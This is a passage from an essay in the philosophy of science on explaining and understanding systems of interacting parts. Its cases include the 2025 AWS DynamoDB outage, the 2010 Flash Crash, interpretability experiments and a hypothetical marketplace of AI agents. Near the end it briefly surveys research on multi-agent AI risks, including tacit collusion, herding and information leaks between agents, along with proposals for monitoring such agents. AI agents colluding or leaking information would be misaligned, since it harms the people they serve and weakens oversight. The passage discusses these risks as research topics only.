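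Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), answer by treating the activity as a process with an input (the tap) and an output (the backward movement). Experimenters intervene on the input or on a stage in between, but never on the whole process at once. Four conditions are together enough to show that a component belongs:

1. Inhibition: blocking the component changes or prevents the output, even though the input is present.
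2. Stimulation: activating the component directly produces the output.
3. Activation: the component becomes active when the input produces the output.
4. Matching: the activity that experimenters block or stimulate is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, as the activity that the input causes.

Without the matching condition, we could combine unrelated results. For example, brushing the worm's head makes the neuron ALML fire faster, and driving ALML to fire much faster than that can kill it, but brushing the head never does.

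On this account, a part is relevant because it lies on a causal path from the input to the output. A relevant part can still fail the tests. For example, both kidneys regulate the balance of water and salts in the blood, but removing one may have no effect because the other compensates.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the revised test can therefore never show that a part does not belong. They also argue that the test turns constitution into ordinary causation, whereas Craver meant to describe a different relation. Tapping the worm changes the input, but the phenomenon is the link between tap and movement, and changing that link would require something like rewiring the worm's brain. This second objection is not a serious problem for someone who wants to repair a system, because a repair mostly requires knowing the steps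 between input and output. Being unable to rule parts out is a greater handicap when there are thousands of candidates.

### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, programs across the internet lost contact with DynamoDB, a database service that Amazon Web Services runs in Northern Virginia. Its address had disappeared from DNS, the internet's address book, so other programs could not find the database even though it had not failed.

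The company traced the cause in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). A program called the Planner regularly writes plans, which list the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently in different locations and copy the plans into the address book. Call two of the copies A and B, and suppose the old plan is number 10 and the new one number 50 (the numbers are only for illustration). The events ran as follows:

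1. A checks once that plan 10 is newer than the plan in force, then starts applying it to one address after another. Unusual delays force it to retry several times.
2. The Planner meanwhile writes many newer plans.
3. B takes plan 50 and quickly applies it to every address.
4. B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than its own.
5. A reaches DynamoDB's main address and overwrites plan 50 with plan 10. Its earlier check is out of date and does not prevent this.
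6. B's clean-up deletes plan 10, which removes every entry for the address.
7. The missing plan leaves the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor can apply another one, so people have to repair it by hand.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which program acts first. Both copies of the Enactor worked as designed, but the design had a defect that appeared when a slow copy and a fast one ran at the same time.

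Decomposition worked here partly because engineers had divided the labour themselves and knew which programs could write to the address book and what each was for. Each link in the sequence also corresponds to an activity in the code, so they could ask what would have happened without it. If A had repeated its check just before writing, or if the clean-up had spared any plan still in use, the address would have survived. Engineers identified the address records as the source within 50 minutes and restored them in a little over two and a half hours. The company then switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race.

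AWS does not explain why A was so slow. That delay set off the failure, but the seven steps explain how a delay from any cause could empty the record.

The outage also shows the trouble with redundancy. If we stop one Enactor on an ordinary day, the other two keep the addresses up to date, so a single Enactor fails the inhibition test just as a single kidney does. But the outage could happen only because more than one Enactor was running.

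### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No economic news explained the fall. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and were back at $39.51 within about four minutes.

That autumn, the staffs of two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published an explanation, which *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes at length. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast automated traders bought some of the contracts, then began buying and reselling them among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded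 more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to the regulators' report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

Trading of this sort raises volume without bringing in new buyers. Because the program's selling target was 9 percent of volume, another 27,000 contracts of volume would raise the target by 2,430. CNN Money (2010) also reported that the program sold more in response to rising volume. By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover.

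This account names parts and activities and puts them in order, as a mechanistic explanation should. Researchers with more detailed records then reached different conclusions about how much each part mattered.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade over four days, including the accounts on both sides. They found that the fastest traders' trading pattern did not significantly change as prices fell, while that of slower market makers did. Together these intermediaries never held more than about 6,000 contracts. During the fall, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, far more than the intermediaries were willing to absorb. These findings count against the idea that the fastest traders set off the crash by suddenly behaving differently. But unchanged behaviour can still contribute to a crash, just as two fixed rules were enough to cause the Amazon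 price spiral. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusions from the link between holdings and prices, since each affects the other. Their records covered only completed trades, so they also could not tell whether the fast traders were reacting to orders that others had placed or withdrawn.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, had the orders, timed to the millisecond. The US government had accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash with large sell orders that he never meant to carry out. Sarao pleaded guilty to this practice, called spoofing, later in 2016, but the plea does not settle how the orders affected the market. His orders were far from the current price, and Aldrich and colleagues found little or no relationship between such distant orders and later prices. They considered the regulators' account sufficient and built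 a simulation in which a large sale in an unsettled market can cause a crash. But they conceded that if some trading programs were monitoring imbalances among distant orders, Sarao's could have driven other traders away, and that nobody could now disprove this possibility.

In the same study, Aldrich and colleagues found two possible causes of the recovery. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later from about the time the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. The exchange's five-second pause had come shortly before. They could not establish whether the pause, the labels or both together brought the buyers back.

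Menkveld and Yueshen, whose paper is also called *The Flash Crash* (2019), point to a breakdown in arbitrage, the trading that keeps prices in different markets aligned. When arbitrage stops, a large seller can reach only the buyers in one market. INSEAD Knowledge reports their finding that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash, which Menkveld and Yueshen call suggestive evidence.

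To apply the inhibition test to Sarao's orders, we would need to know how thousands of other programs would have responded without them. Better records of the afternoon could not provide this information, because an order book contains only each program's response to the inputs it received. Aldrich and colleagues note that analysts have neither the specifications of those programs nor any way to replicate the conditions.

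A mechanist can fairly call this a shortage of data rather than a failure of mechanistic explanation. Amazon's engineers had the code. With the code of every trading program, the regulators could have rerun the afternoon with and without Sarao, although they could not have reproduced the human traders' decisions this way.

### A processor with no secrets

Access to every part is not always enough either. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording made this point in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by using the methods neuroscientists use on brains to study a complete simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor design behind the Apple I and the Atari 2600 games console. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours.

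Jonas and Kording removed each of the processor's roughly 3,500 transistors in turn, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Some removals stopped one game and left the others running. The transistors involved help with elementary operations, such as adding two bits, that one game's code needs and another's does not, so calling them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading. The researchers also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although their function was not directly related to brightness. A statistical search for common patterns of activity picked out signals related to the processor's clock and to reading and writing memory. But none of the methods recovered the organisation that an engineer would draw, with registers that hold numbers, a decoder that interprets instructions and a unit that does arithmetic.

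The 6502 undoubtedly has that organisation, so the study is evidence against the methods, not against the existence of a mechanism. Better experiments were available, such as running a single instruction instead of a whole game, which would have come much closer to identifying what each part does. The stimulation test would rule out a supposed Donkey Kong transistor, because switching it on does not start the game, but the same test would rule out nearly every transistor the game needs.

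The deeper difficulty is choosing which parts to use in the explanation. An account of the processor in terms of its transistors would be true, but it would not show how the machine carries out a program. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that the new mechanists have not said clearly enough which parts and which level a good explanation should use. Engineers can answer this for the 6502 from its design, but they can't do the same for a trained language model because nobody designed its internal parts.

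### Looking inside a single model

Researchers who study a language model can read and change every value in it while it runs, much as Jonas and Kording could with the processor. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines their field partly by its aim of finding causal explanations that an experiment could refute. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) connects this work to the new mechanists, who hold that researchers should alter the parts of a proposed mechanism one by one.

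The main improvement on removing transistors is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching. As *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) explains, the experimenter sets an internal variable to the value it would have had if the model had received a different input. This nearly guarantees that Craver and colleagues' matching condition is met, because the experimenter uses only values that the model produces in normal operation.

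*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies the idea to a model's explanations of itself. The experiment tests whether an explanation draws on an internal record of which cue the model received. Let h be the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one point in the network, and let v be a direction of length 1 that separates the state after cue X from the state after cue X′. Writing ⟨h, v⟩ for the amount of h that lies along v, the two interventions are

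erase: h − ⟨h, v⟩v

replace: h + (⟨h′, v⟩ − ⟨h, v⟩)v

where h′ is the state on a normal run with the other cue. If h is (3, 4), v is (1, 0) and h′ is (−2, 5), erasing gives (0, 4) and replacing gives (−2, 4). If the explanation uses this part of the state, erasing should move it away from cue X, and replacing should move it towards X′. The experimenters cannot turn up the strength of either intervention until something happens, which makes a negative result informative.

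A "part" in such an experiment is a direction that may involve thousands of artificial neurons. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step lies causally between input and output. They reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

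### From one model to a group

Interpretability can improve the description of a component. Studying a single agent was enough to find the source of the naming game's preference for M and of Itkin's critical group size. In both cases, the experimenters had set simple rules of interaction.

Agents working on an open-ended task are harder to analyse, even with a full log. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each log, people identified the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success, and the agent responsible for it. Language models then tried to do the same. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5 percent of the time, and the best for finding the step was right only 14.2 percent of the time. Newer models may well do better.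 But these methods mostly rely on reading the log rather than changing a step and rerunning the system, and a log, like an order book, doesn't show what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

Some failures have no decisive step. Suppose 101 agents vote and a bad proposal passes by 60 to 41. Changing any one vote would not change the result, so no agent passes the inhibition test. Changing ten yes votes would defeat the proposal, but there are about 75 billion ways to choose those ten. We can explain the result by the number of yes votes, or by whatever led so many agents to vote alike. Looking for the agent that carried the motion would be a mistake, because no single agent performed that function. Similarly, the invented names in Jones and Hauert's shared store outlasted the memory of every agent that used them.

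An agent can also change roles, writing code in the morning and checking another agent's code in the afternoon. If an experimenter blocks the agent in the afternoon and compares the result with its morning activity, the matching condition fails. Wimsatt suggests that evolved systems in particular may need several complementary decompositions. For a group of agents, one decomposition might list the agents and another the roles, with a record of which agent held which role at each moment.

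A mechanistic explanation also has to set a boundary. Wimsatt asks for an explicit bottom level, the lowest at which the explanation has to mention specific parts, and a top level broad enough to include all the relevant parts. In the DynamoDB failure, the bottom level was the Enactors and their plans, and the top level was the system that maintained the address book. The top level of the Flash Crash is much less clear, since an explanation confined to the E-mini would leave out the share exchanges and the late trade reports. Agents that read web pages, answer strangers' emails and start further agents have no obvious top level.

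### The shape of a network

Sometimes the pattern of connections explains what a group does, and the details of the parts hardly matter. Suppose 1,000 agents are connected in a ring and each passes any news to its two neighbours. News from one agent takes 500 steps to reach the agent opposite. If 999 agents connect only to a central one, news reaches everybody in at most two steps, but removing the central agent cuts the others off from one another. These results hold for any agents that pass on what they receive.

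The philosopher Philippe Huneman (2010) calls such explanations topological and distinguishes them from mechanistic ones. One of his examples is the robustness of ecosystems. In some networks of species, a few species have many links and most have few, so a random extinction will probably remove a species with few links and leave the rest of the network connected. We can work this out from the shape of the network without knowing how any particular species feeds or breeds. Like a minimal model, the explanation covers many different systems.

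Mechanists reply that a network describes organisation, which their definition has always included. Craver argued in *The Explanatory Power of Network Models* (2016) that a network explains only if its links stand for the right kind of relation in the world. A diagram that links agents whose opinions are correlated might have the same shape as a diagram of who writes to whom, but only the second explains how fast news travels. This reply is strong because it shows that topological explanations still depend on facts about causes. In making it, mechanists also concede a good deal to Huneman, because once we know that every agent forwards its messages, studying the agents further adds nothing to the explanation of the 500 steps.

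Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen answer a different complaint, that listing parts and their jobs leaves out how a system changes over time. In what they call dynamic mechanistic explanation, researchers break the system into parts, then use equations to work out what the parts do together. Their main example is the body's daily clock. In fruit flies, a gene codes for a protein that, after a delay, shuts the gene down. A mathematical model can show that the protein's level keeps rising and falling under realistic conditions instead of settling, which a diagram of the loop cannot show.

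The later hours of the Amazon outage need an explanation of this kind. DynamoDB was working again at 2:25 a.m., but customers still could not start new virtual machines. The programs that manage the physical servers hold a temporary lease on each one, and many of these leases had expired during the outage. AWS reports that these programs had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out, and the retries added to the queue.

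An example with invented numbers shows how such a system gets stuck. Suppose a manager can renew 100 leases a minute and a request expires after ten minutes. If 900 servers need leases at once, all of them have one within nine minutes. If 5,000 need them, the first 1,000 succeed and the other 4,000 requests expire. The manager queues new requests behind the 4,000 expired ones, which take 40 minutes to clear, so the new requests expire too. The system stays stuck although no part is broken and the original cause has gone. The engineers' remedy fits this explanation. From 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and restarted managers, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease.

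To explain the jam, we need to know how fast the parts work as well as what they do. Engineers can measure those rates fairly easily for a queue. For language-model agents, researchers have to estimate how each agent responds to the others, as Itkin did with fitted formulas, and repeat the work when the model or the prompt changes.

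## What understanding the whole would require

People who say they want to understand a system of interacting agents may want to predict what it will do, know what would happen if they changed it, have a theory short enough to write down, or grasp for themselves why it behaves as it does. These aims often go together, but achieving one does not guarantee achieving another, so a formula fitted to each agent's responses may be all that one person needs and useless to another.

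### One marketplace, four aims

Imagine a marketplace in which 1,000 language-model agents, working for different companies, buy and sell computing time by the hour. On some days the price swings wildly.

The operator wants to know a day ahead how many servers to keep ready. A program trained on past logs predicts 19 out of 20 days with wild swings and rarely raises a false alarm. It relies mainly on small test bids, which agents tend to place the evening before. But the operator can predict the swings this way without knowing how to prevent them. Banning test bids, for example, might change nothing, because agents may place them when they expect a shortage, and the shortage may be what starts the swings.

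The regulator wants to prevent wild price swings. On 100 of 200 days, picked at random, the regulator has the exchange send its hourly price report to half of the agents an hour late. The price swings wildly on 24 of the ordinary days and on 6 of the days with the delay. The regulator now has good evidence that the delay works, but can't tell which days will be wild or why the delay helps.

The scientist wants a compact theory. Let d(n) be the percentage by which the price in hour n exceeds its normal level. Agents put off buying when the latest report shows a high price and buy early when it shows a low one, so

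d(n+1) = −k × d(n)

where k measures how strongly the agents react as a group. If k is 0.8, a 10 percent rise leads to an 8 percent fall, then a 6.4 percent rise, and the swings fade. If k is 1.2, the same rise leads to a 12 percent fall and a 14.4 percent rise, and the swings grow. With the regulator's delay, half of the agents react to a report that is an hour older:

d(n+1) = −0.6 × d(n) − 0.6 × d(n−1)

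A 10 percent rise now leads to deviations of −6, −2.4, +5.0 and −1.6 percent, and the price settles. The theory explains the regulator's result, but the operator cannot use it to predict when the next shortage will come.

A person can also see why the delay helps without solving either equation. Agents overshoot together when they all react to the same number at the same moment, but their reactions partly cancel out when they happen at different times. Someone can understand this without knowing k, and so without knowing whether the swings would fade by themselves. It is harder to separate understanding from knowing what interventions would do, because a person who had no idea what any change would do could hardly claim to see why the price swings. But they may not know what every change would do. For example, they may not foresee that agents could respond to a permanent delay by buying the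 latest report from one another.

### Seeing consequences without calculating them

Philosophers of science did not always take this kind of understanding seriously. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Carl Hempel considered understanding a subjective by-product of science. The philosopher Henk de Regt, at first with Dennis Dieks, made it testable. According to de Regt's 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a particular context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. Scientists understand a phenomenon if their explanation of it is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent.

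The market equation passes this test, unlike a complete list of the agents' weights, because anyone can see from the equation that stronger reactions make larger swings. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats de Regt's account as complementary to Wilkenfeld's, in which understanding something means compressing information about it. But a short description can still fail de Regt's test. The rule of the Game of Life fits in one sentence, yet nobody can tell from reading it what will become of the R pentomino.

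A reviewer of the book objected that just-so stories seem to meet de Regt's conditions. The story "The agents panicked, and the delay gave them time to calm down" is easy to follow and fits the regulator's trial. But it suggests delaying the report for everybody should work at least as well. In the scientist's theory, delaying it for everybody gives d(n+1) = −1.2 × d(n−1), and the swings still grow. Both explanations are intelligible, so the regulator would need another trial to choose between them.

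### When nobody can follow every step

Paul Humphreys's accounts of fusion and transformation concerned what exists, but he also wrote about what people can know of a computation. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) quotes his 2009 definition, under which a process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes a stricter definition, under which a process is essentially opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

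If each of the 1,000 agents writes 100 messages of 300 words a day, the daily log contains 30 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, to read one day's messages, and would still know nothing about the calculations that produced them.

However, the definition covers only relevant elements, and relevance depends on the question. To explain why one agent sold at a loss, we may have to read its messages. If the market equation is correct, the wording of those messages hardly matters for explaining the market's swings, much as the positions of individual molecules do not matter when a macro level is closed. A process can therefore be opaque in detail while one of its large-scale effects is easy to understand.

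Conversely, the operator's forecasting program could be short enough to read in full and still be opaque in a broader sense, because nobody knows why test bids come before wild days. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, draw on this broader notion of opacity from the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who observed that climate modellers do not always know which features of a model account for its successes and failures.

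### Errors that belong to no single part

In 2010 Johannes Lenhard and Winsberg argued that modellers may be unable to trace a climate model's errors to any one of its modules. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their reasons. The modules for the atmosphere, clouds, oceans and so on act on one another throughout a run, so nobody can study each separately and then combine the results. Modellers also add kludges, makeshift fixes that improve the model at the time, and later modules depend on them. As a result, Lenhard and Winsberg say, modellers lack analytic understanding, the ability to tell how much each module contributes to the model's successes and failures.

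Suppose a faulty cloud module makes the simulated climate 2 degrees too cold, so modellers tune the sea-ice module to add 2 degrees, which makes the temperature correct. If they then replace the cloud module with a perfect one, the climate becomes 2 degrees too warm, and the new module appears to be at fault.

O'Loughlin replies that climate scientists do find the sources of errors. At the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, a model became too warm when scientists gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the problem mainly to how it forms clouds when aerosols are present. A holist could answer that the cloud module was to blame only in combination with the rest of the model, but O'Loughlin points out that one could reject any diagnosis on the same grounds.

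Agents that have adapted to one another can be in the same position as the tuned modules. Suppose a seller's agent quotes 20 hours for jobs that take 30, and a buyer's agent has learned to add half to every quote. The seller then installs a new agent that quotes 30.

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Hours reserved | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes 20 | Adds half | 30 | None |
| Quotes 30 | Adds half | 45 | 15 too many |
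| Quotes 20 | Trusts the quote | 20 | 10 too few |
| Quotes 30 | Trusts the quote | 30 | None |

Replacing either agent alone causes an error, and replacing both causes none. The table completely explains the 15 wasted hours, but there is no good answer to how many of them are the seller's fault. I think Lenhard and Winsberg's argument applies to agents, but as a limit on assigning errors to single parts, not on explaining them. The practical difficulty is the size of the table, which would have 1,048,576 rows for 20 agents with two versions each.

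In some ways agents are easier to diagnose than climate modules, because engineers can read the messages between them and replace one at a time. But agents may keep adapting during the test. After a few weeks the buyer's agent may learn to trust the new quotes, so the effect of the replacement depends on when someone measures it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes a similar problem in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder does best to bid what the item is worth to it. However, when bidding programs keep adjusting to one another, their bids can fail to settle at those values, so an observer can't safely infer the values from the bids.

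### Concepts that the parts do not need

The quantity k in the market equation appears in no agent's code. Humphreys uses the term conceptual emergence for cases where people must introduce a new way of representing something to understand it or represent it effectively. In *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, Humphreys first distinguishes transparent representations, which people can examine and interpret, from opaque ones. A CT scanner's internal record, a sinogram, is opaque to most people, but a mathematical operation (the inverse Radon transformation) turns it into a recognisable image. Humphreys had heard that expert radiographers can read some sinograms directly, so opacity, like de Regt's intelligibility, depends on skill.

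Humphreys's main example is neural networks that recognise images. Each layer holds only numbers, and at first nobody understood well why the networks succeeded. Researchers then found a way to map the numbers in a layer back to patterns of pixels. They found that the first layer represented edges, and the next layer combinations of edges. Humphreys thinks this discovery makes the networks seem less emergent than they first did, because the later representations are composed of the earlier ones.

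Humphreys leaves open whether the transformation reveals the edges or creates them. We can ask the same about k, which might only reflect how the scientist averaged the records. The best check is to intervene. If k were an artefact, we would have no reason to expect the market to calm down when half the agents get the report late and to keep swinging when they all do. We may still fail to understand the whole. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* quotes Alvarado and Humphreys, who ask whether some representations that match no familiar concept will remain unknowable for ever.

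### Would a perfect simulation be enough?

Suppose the operator had a perfect copy of the marketplace, including the companies behind the agents and everything the agents read. The operator could find out what a delay, a fee or a new agent would do by making the change in the copy and running it. A defender of simulation can say that this is the only kind of understanding that matters, because someone who can answer every what-if question seems to have everything an explanation could provide.

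Krenn and colleagues disagree. They imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every chemical reaction and particle experiment, and argue that scientists would still want to know how it makes its predictions. If a computer found the best possible battery material, they would not call this understanding unless chemists could apply the underlying principle elsewhere without the computer. There are also too many what-if questions to test them all. A marketplace with 30 rules that can each be on or off has more than a billion versions, and running each for a minute would take about 2,000 years. The operator has to know which changes are worth trying, and the copy does not provide that knowledge.

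Still, people can learn from a simulation by experimenting on it, as the climate scientists did. Krenn and colleagues describe how researchers found recurring patterns in molecular simulations. The researchers named these patterns glycoblocks and can now use them to design new structures without simulating the whole system. I agree with the critics about the copy itself and with its defenders about its uses. The copy would satisfy the operator and the regulator almost completely. The scientist would have to study it much as they would the real market, though they could work faster and without harming anyone.

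### When only an AI system can follow the reasons

The scientist might also delegate this work to an AI system that answers every what-if question about the marketplace correctly, using a theory that no person can follow. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) compares this with chess, where the strongest grandmasters can't always explain an engine's move but trust it because the engine wins. Scientists might be unable to argue about such theories, extend them or tell when they fail. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (2024) treats an AI oracle as a theory of low intelligibility and argues that scientists value highly intelligible ones.

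If the AI system itself can foresee the effect of a delay without running the copy, it seems to pass something like de Regt's test for understanding the market. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) reports a further condition from Krenn and colleagues, that the system can transfer its understanding to a human expert. Although this is a good test of whether people will benefit, it is a poor test of whether the system understands, because a physicist who cannot explain relativity to a child may still understand it.

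People can reasonably trust a method they do not understand. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers may use opaque machine learning to reconstruct images of black holes, provided they check the results with other, independent methods. Doboszewski and Elder are more worried about the simulations of hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, because scientists do not fully understand those simulations and a learning system that relies on them has the same problem.

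Markets seldom collapse, so the AI system has a much shorter record of predicting collapses than a chess engine has of winning games. Even if the system has been right about all ten collapses so far, its true error rate for collapses could still be as high as 26 percent (at 95 percent confidence). The operator may need no theory for its daily forecasts, because they can be checked against hundreds of ordinary days. People have much more reason to want to follow the argument behind a forecast about a collapse.

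They also have reason to want this when someone must justify a decision. *Deep opacity and AI* traces the whole concern about opacity to the human practice of explaining and justifying what we do, and calls for justification "to an extent" instead of full transparency. A regulator who imposes a costly delay owes the companies reasons they can examine and dispute. Saying "the system recommends it" would not be enough, though the regulator does not need to follow every step.

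### What researchers want to measure

Hammond and colleagues complain that developers test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. They propose, among other things:

- testing agents with varied partners, including hostile ones, and testing whether groups can do dangerous things that single agents cannot;
- monitoring how often agents deal with people and with one another, whether they form clusters, and how central particular agents become;
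- simulating large populations with smaller models fine-tuned to stand in for more advanced ones, and checking how well simulations match real deployments;
- publishing "ecosystem graphs", which record how data, models and products depend on one another, and "reward reports", which document agents that keep learning after release.

They also call for theories of how groups acquire capabilities and goals. They say that existing measures take too much computation and have not yet proved useful, and that some may require information about deployed agents that outsiders and rival developers do not have. That would be a serious obstacle in a marketplace where every company brings its own agent.

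One of their experiments shows how errors build up in a chain. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and then answered factual questions about them. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. If every rewrite lost the same proportion, the loss was about 6 percent each, and measuring one rewrite would have been enough to predict the rest. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues that single-agent safety evaluations cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents. This is plausible for tests that omit the inputs a group would supply, but it is too strong as a general claim, since tests of one agent with the right memories explained the naming game's preference for M.

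Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov's *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) classifies 17 risks, such as herding, tacit collusion and agents abandoning a system they distrust. The researchers developed many of these from imagined scenarios in electricity grids and welfare offices, so the list is more a source of hypotheses than evidence of how often the risks occur. The paper also introduces Agentology, a graphical language for drawing who interacts with whom and how a process unfolds. It has rules for drawing diagrams but does not yet have a semantics, which would define what a diagram formally implies. Adding one would be a step towards a compact theory and is one of the paper's four goals for future research, alongside finding all the domains at risk, finding general patterns and preventing the harm.

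Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, want to replace trial and error in the design of agent groups. They define the collaboration gain as

Γ = performance of the group / best performance of a single agent with the same resources

Suppose five agents together solve 72 of 100 tasks, and one agent alone solves 60. If the single agent solves 75 when given as much computing as all five, Γ is 72/75 = 0.96, and collaboration has gained nothing. To find out what makes groups work, researchers would change one design factor, such as who communicates with whom, see whether performance improves, and check that Γ exceeds 1. Two other measures track the discussion. Content entropy is 1 bit if half of the contributions propose one solution and half another, and 0 if all propose the same one. Fan and colleagues warn that falling entropy can also mean that the agents have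 ignored key information and agreed too soon. Evolutionary distance adds up how much the meaning of each agent's contribution has changed since the last round.

Critics from systems theory object that studying separate factors loses sight of the whole. Fan and colleagues answer that biologists also study individual genes to understand the complexity of life. This is a fair defence of starting with single factors, but the buyer and seller show the danger of stopping there. A researcher who started from the old pair and changed one agent at a time would reject both the honest seller and the trusting buyer, even though they work perfectly together.

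Γ compares how well groups perform but does not measure whether anybody understands them. De Regt's criterion could fill that gap, and Krenn and colleagues favour it partly because researchers can use it in experiments. Before the operator tries a new rule in a simulation, the people who run the marketplace could write down which way they expect the price to move and why. If the simulation usually predicts the real market correctly but their guesses are no better than chance, they have a good forecasting tool but do not yet understand the market.
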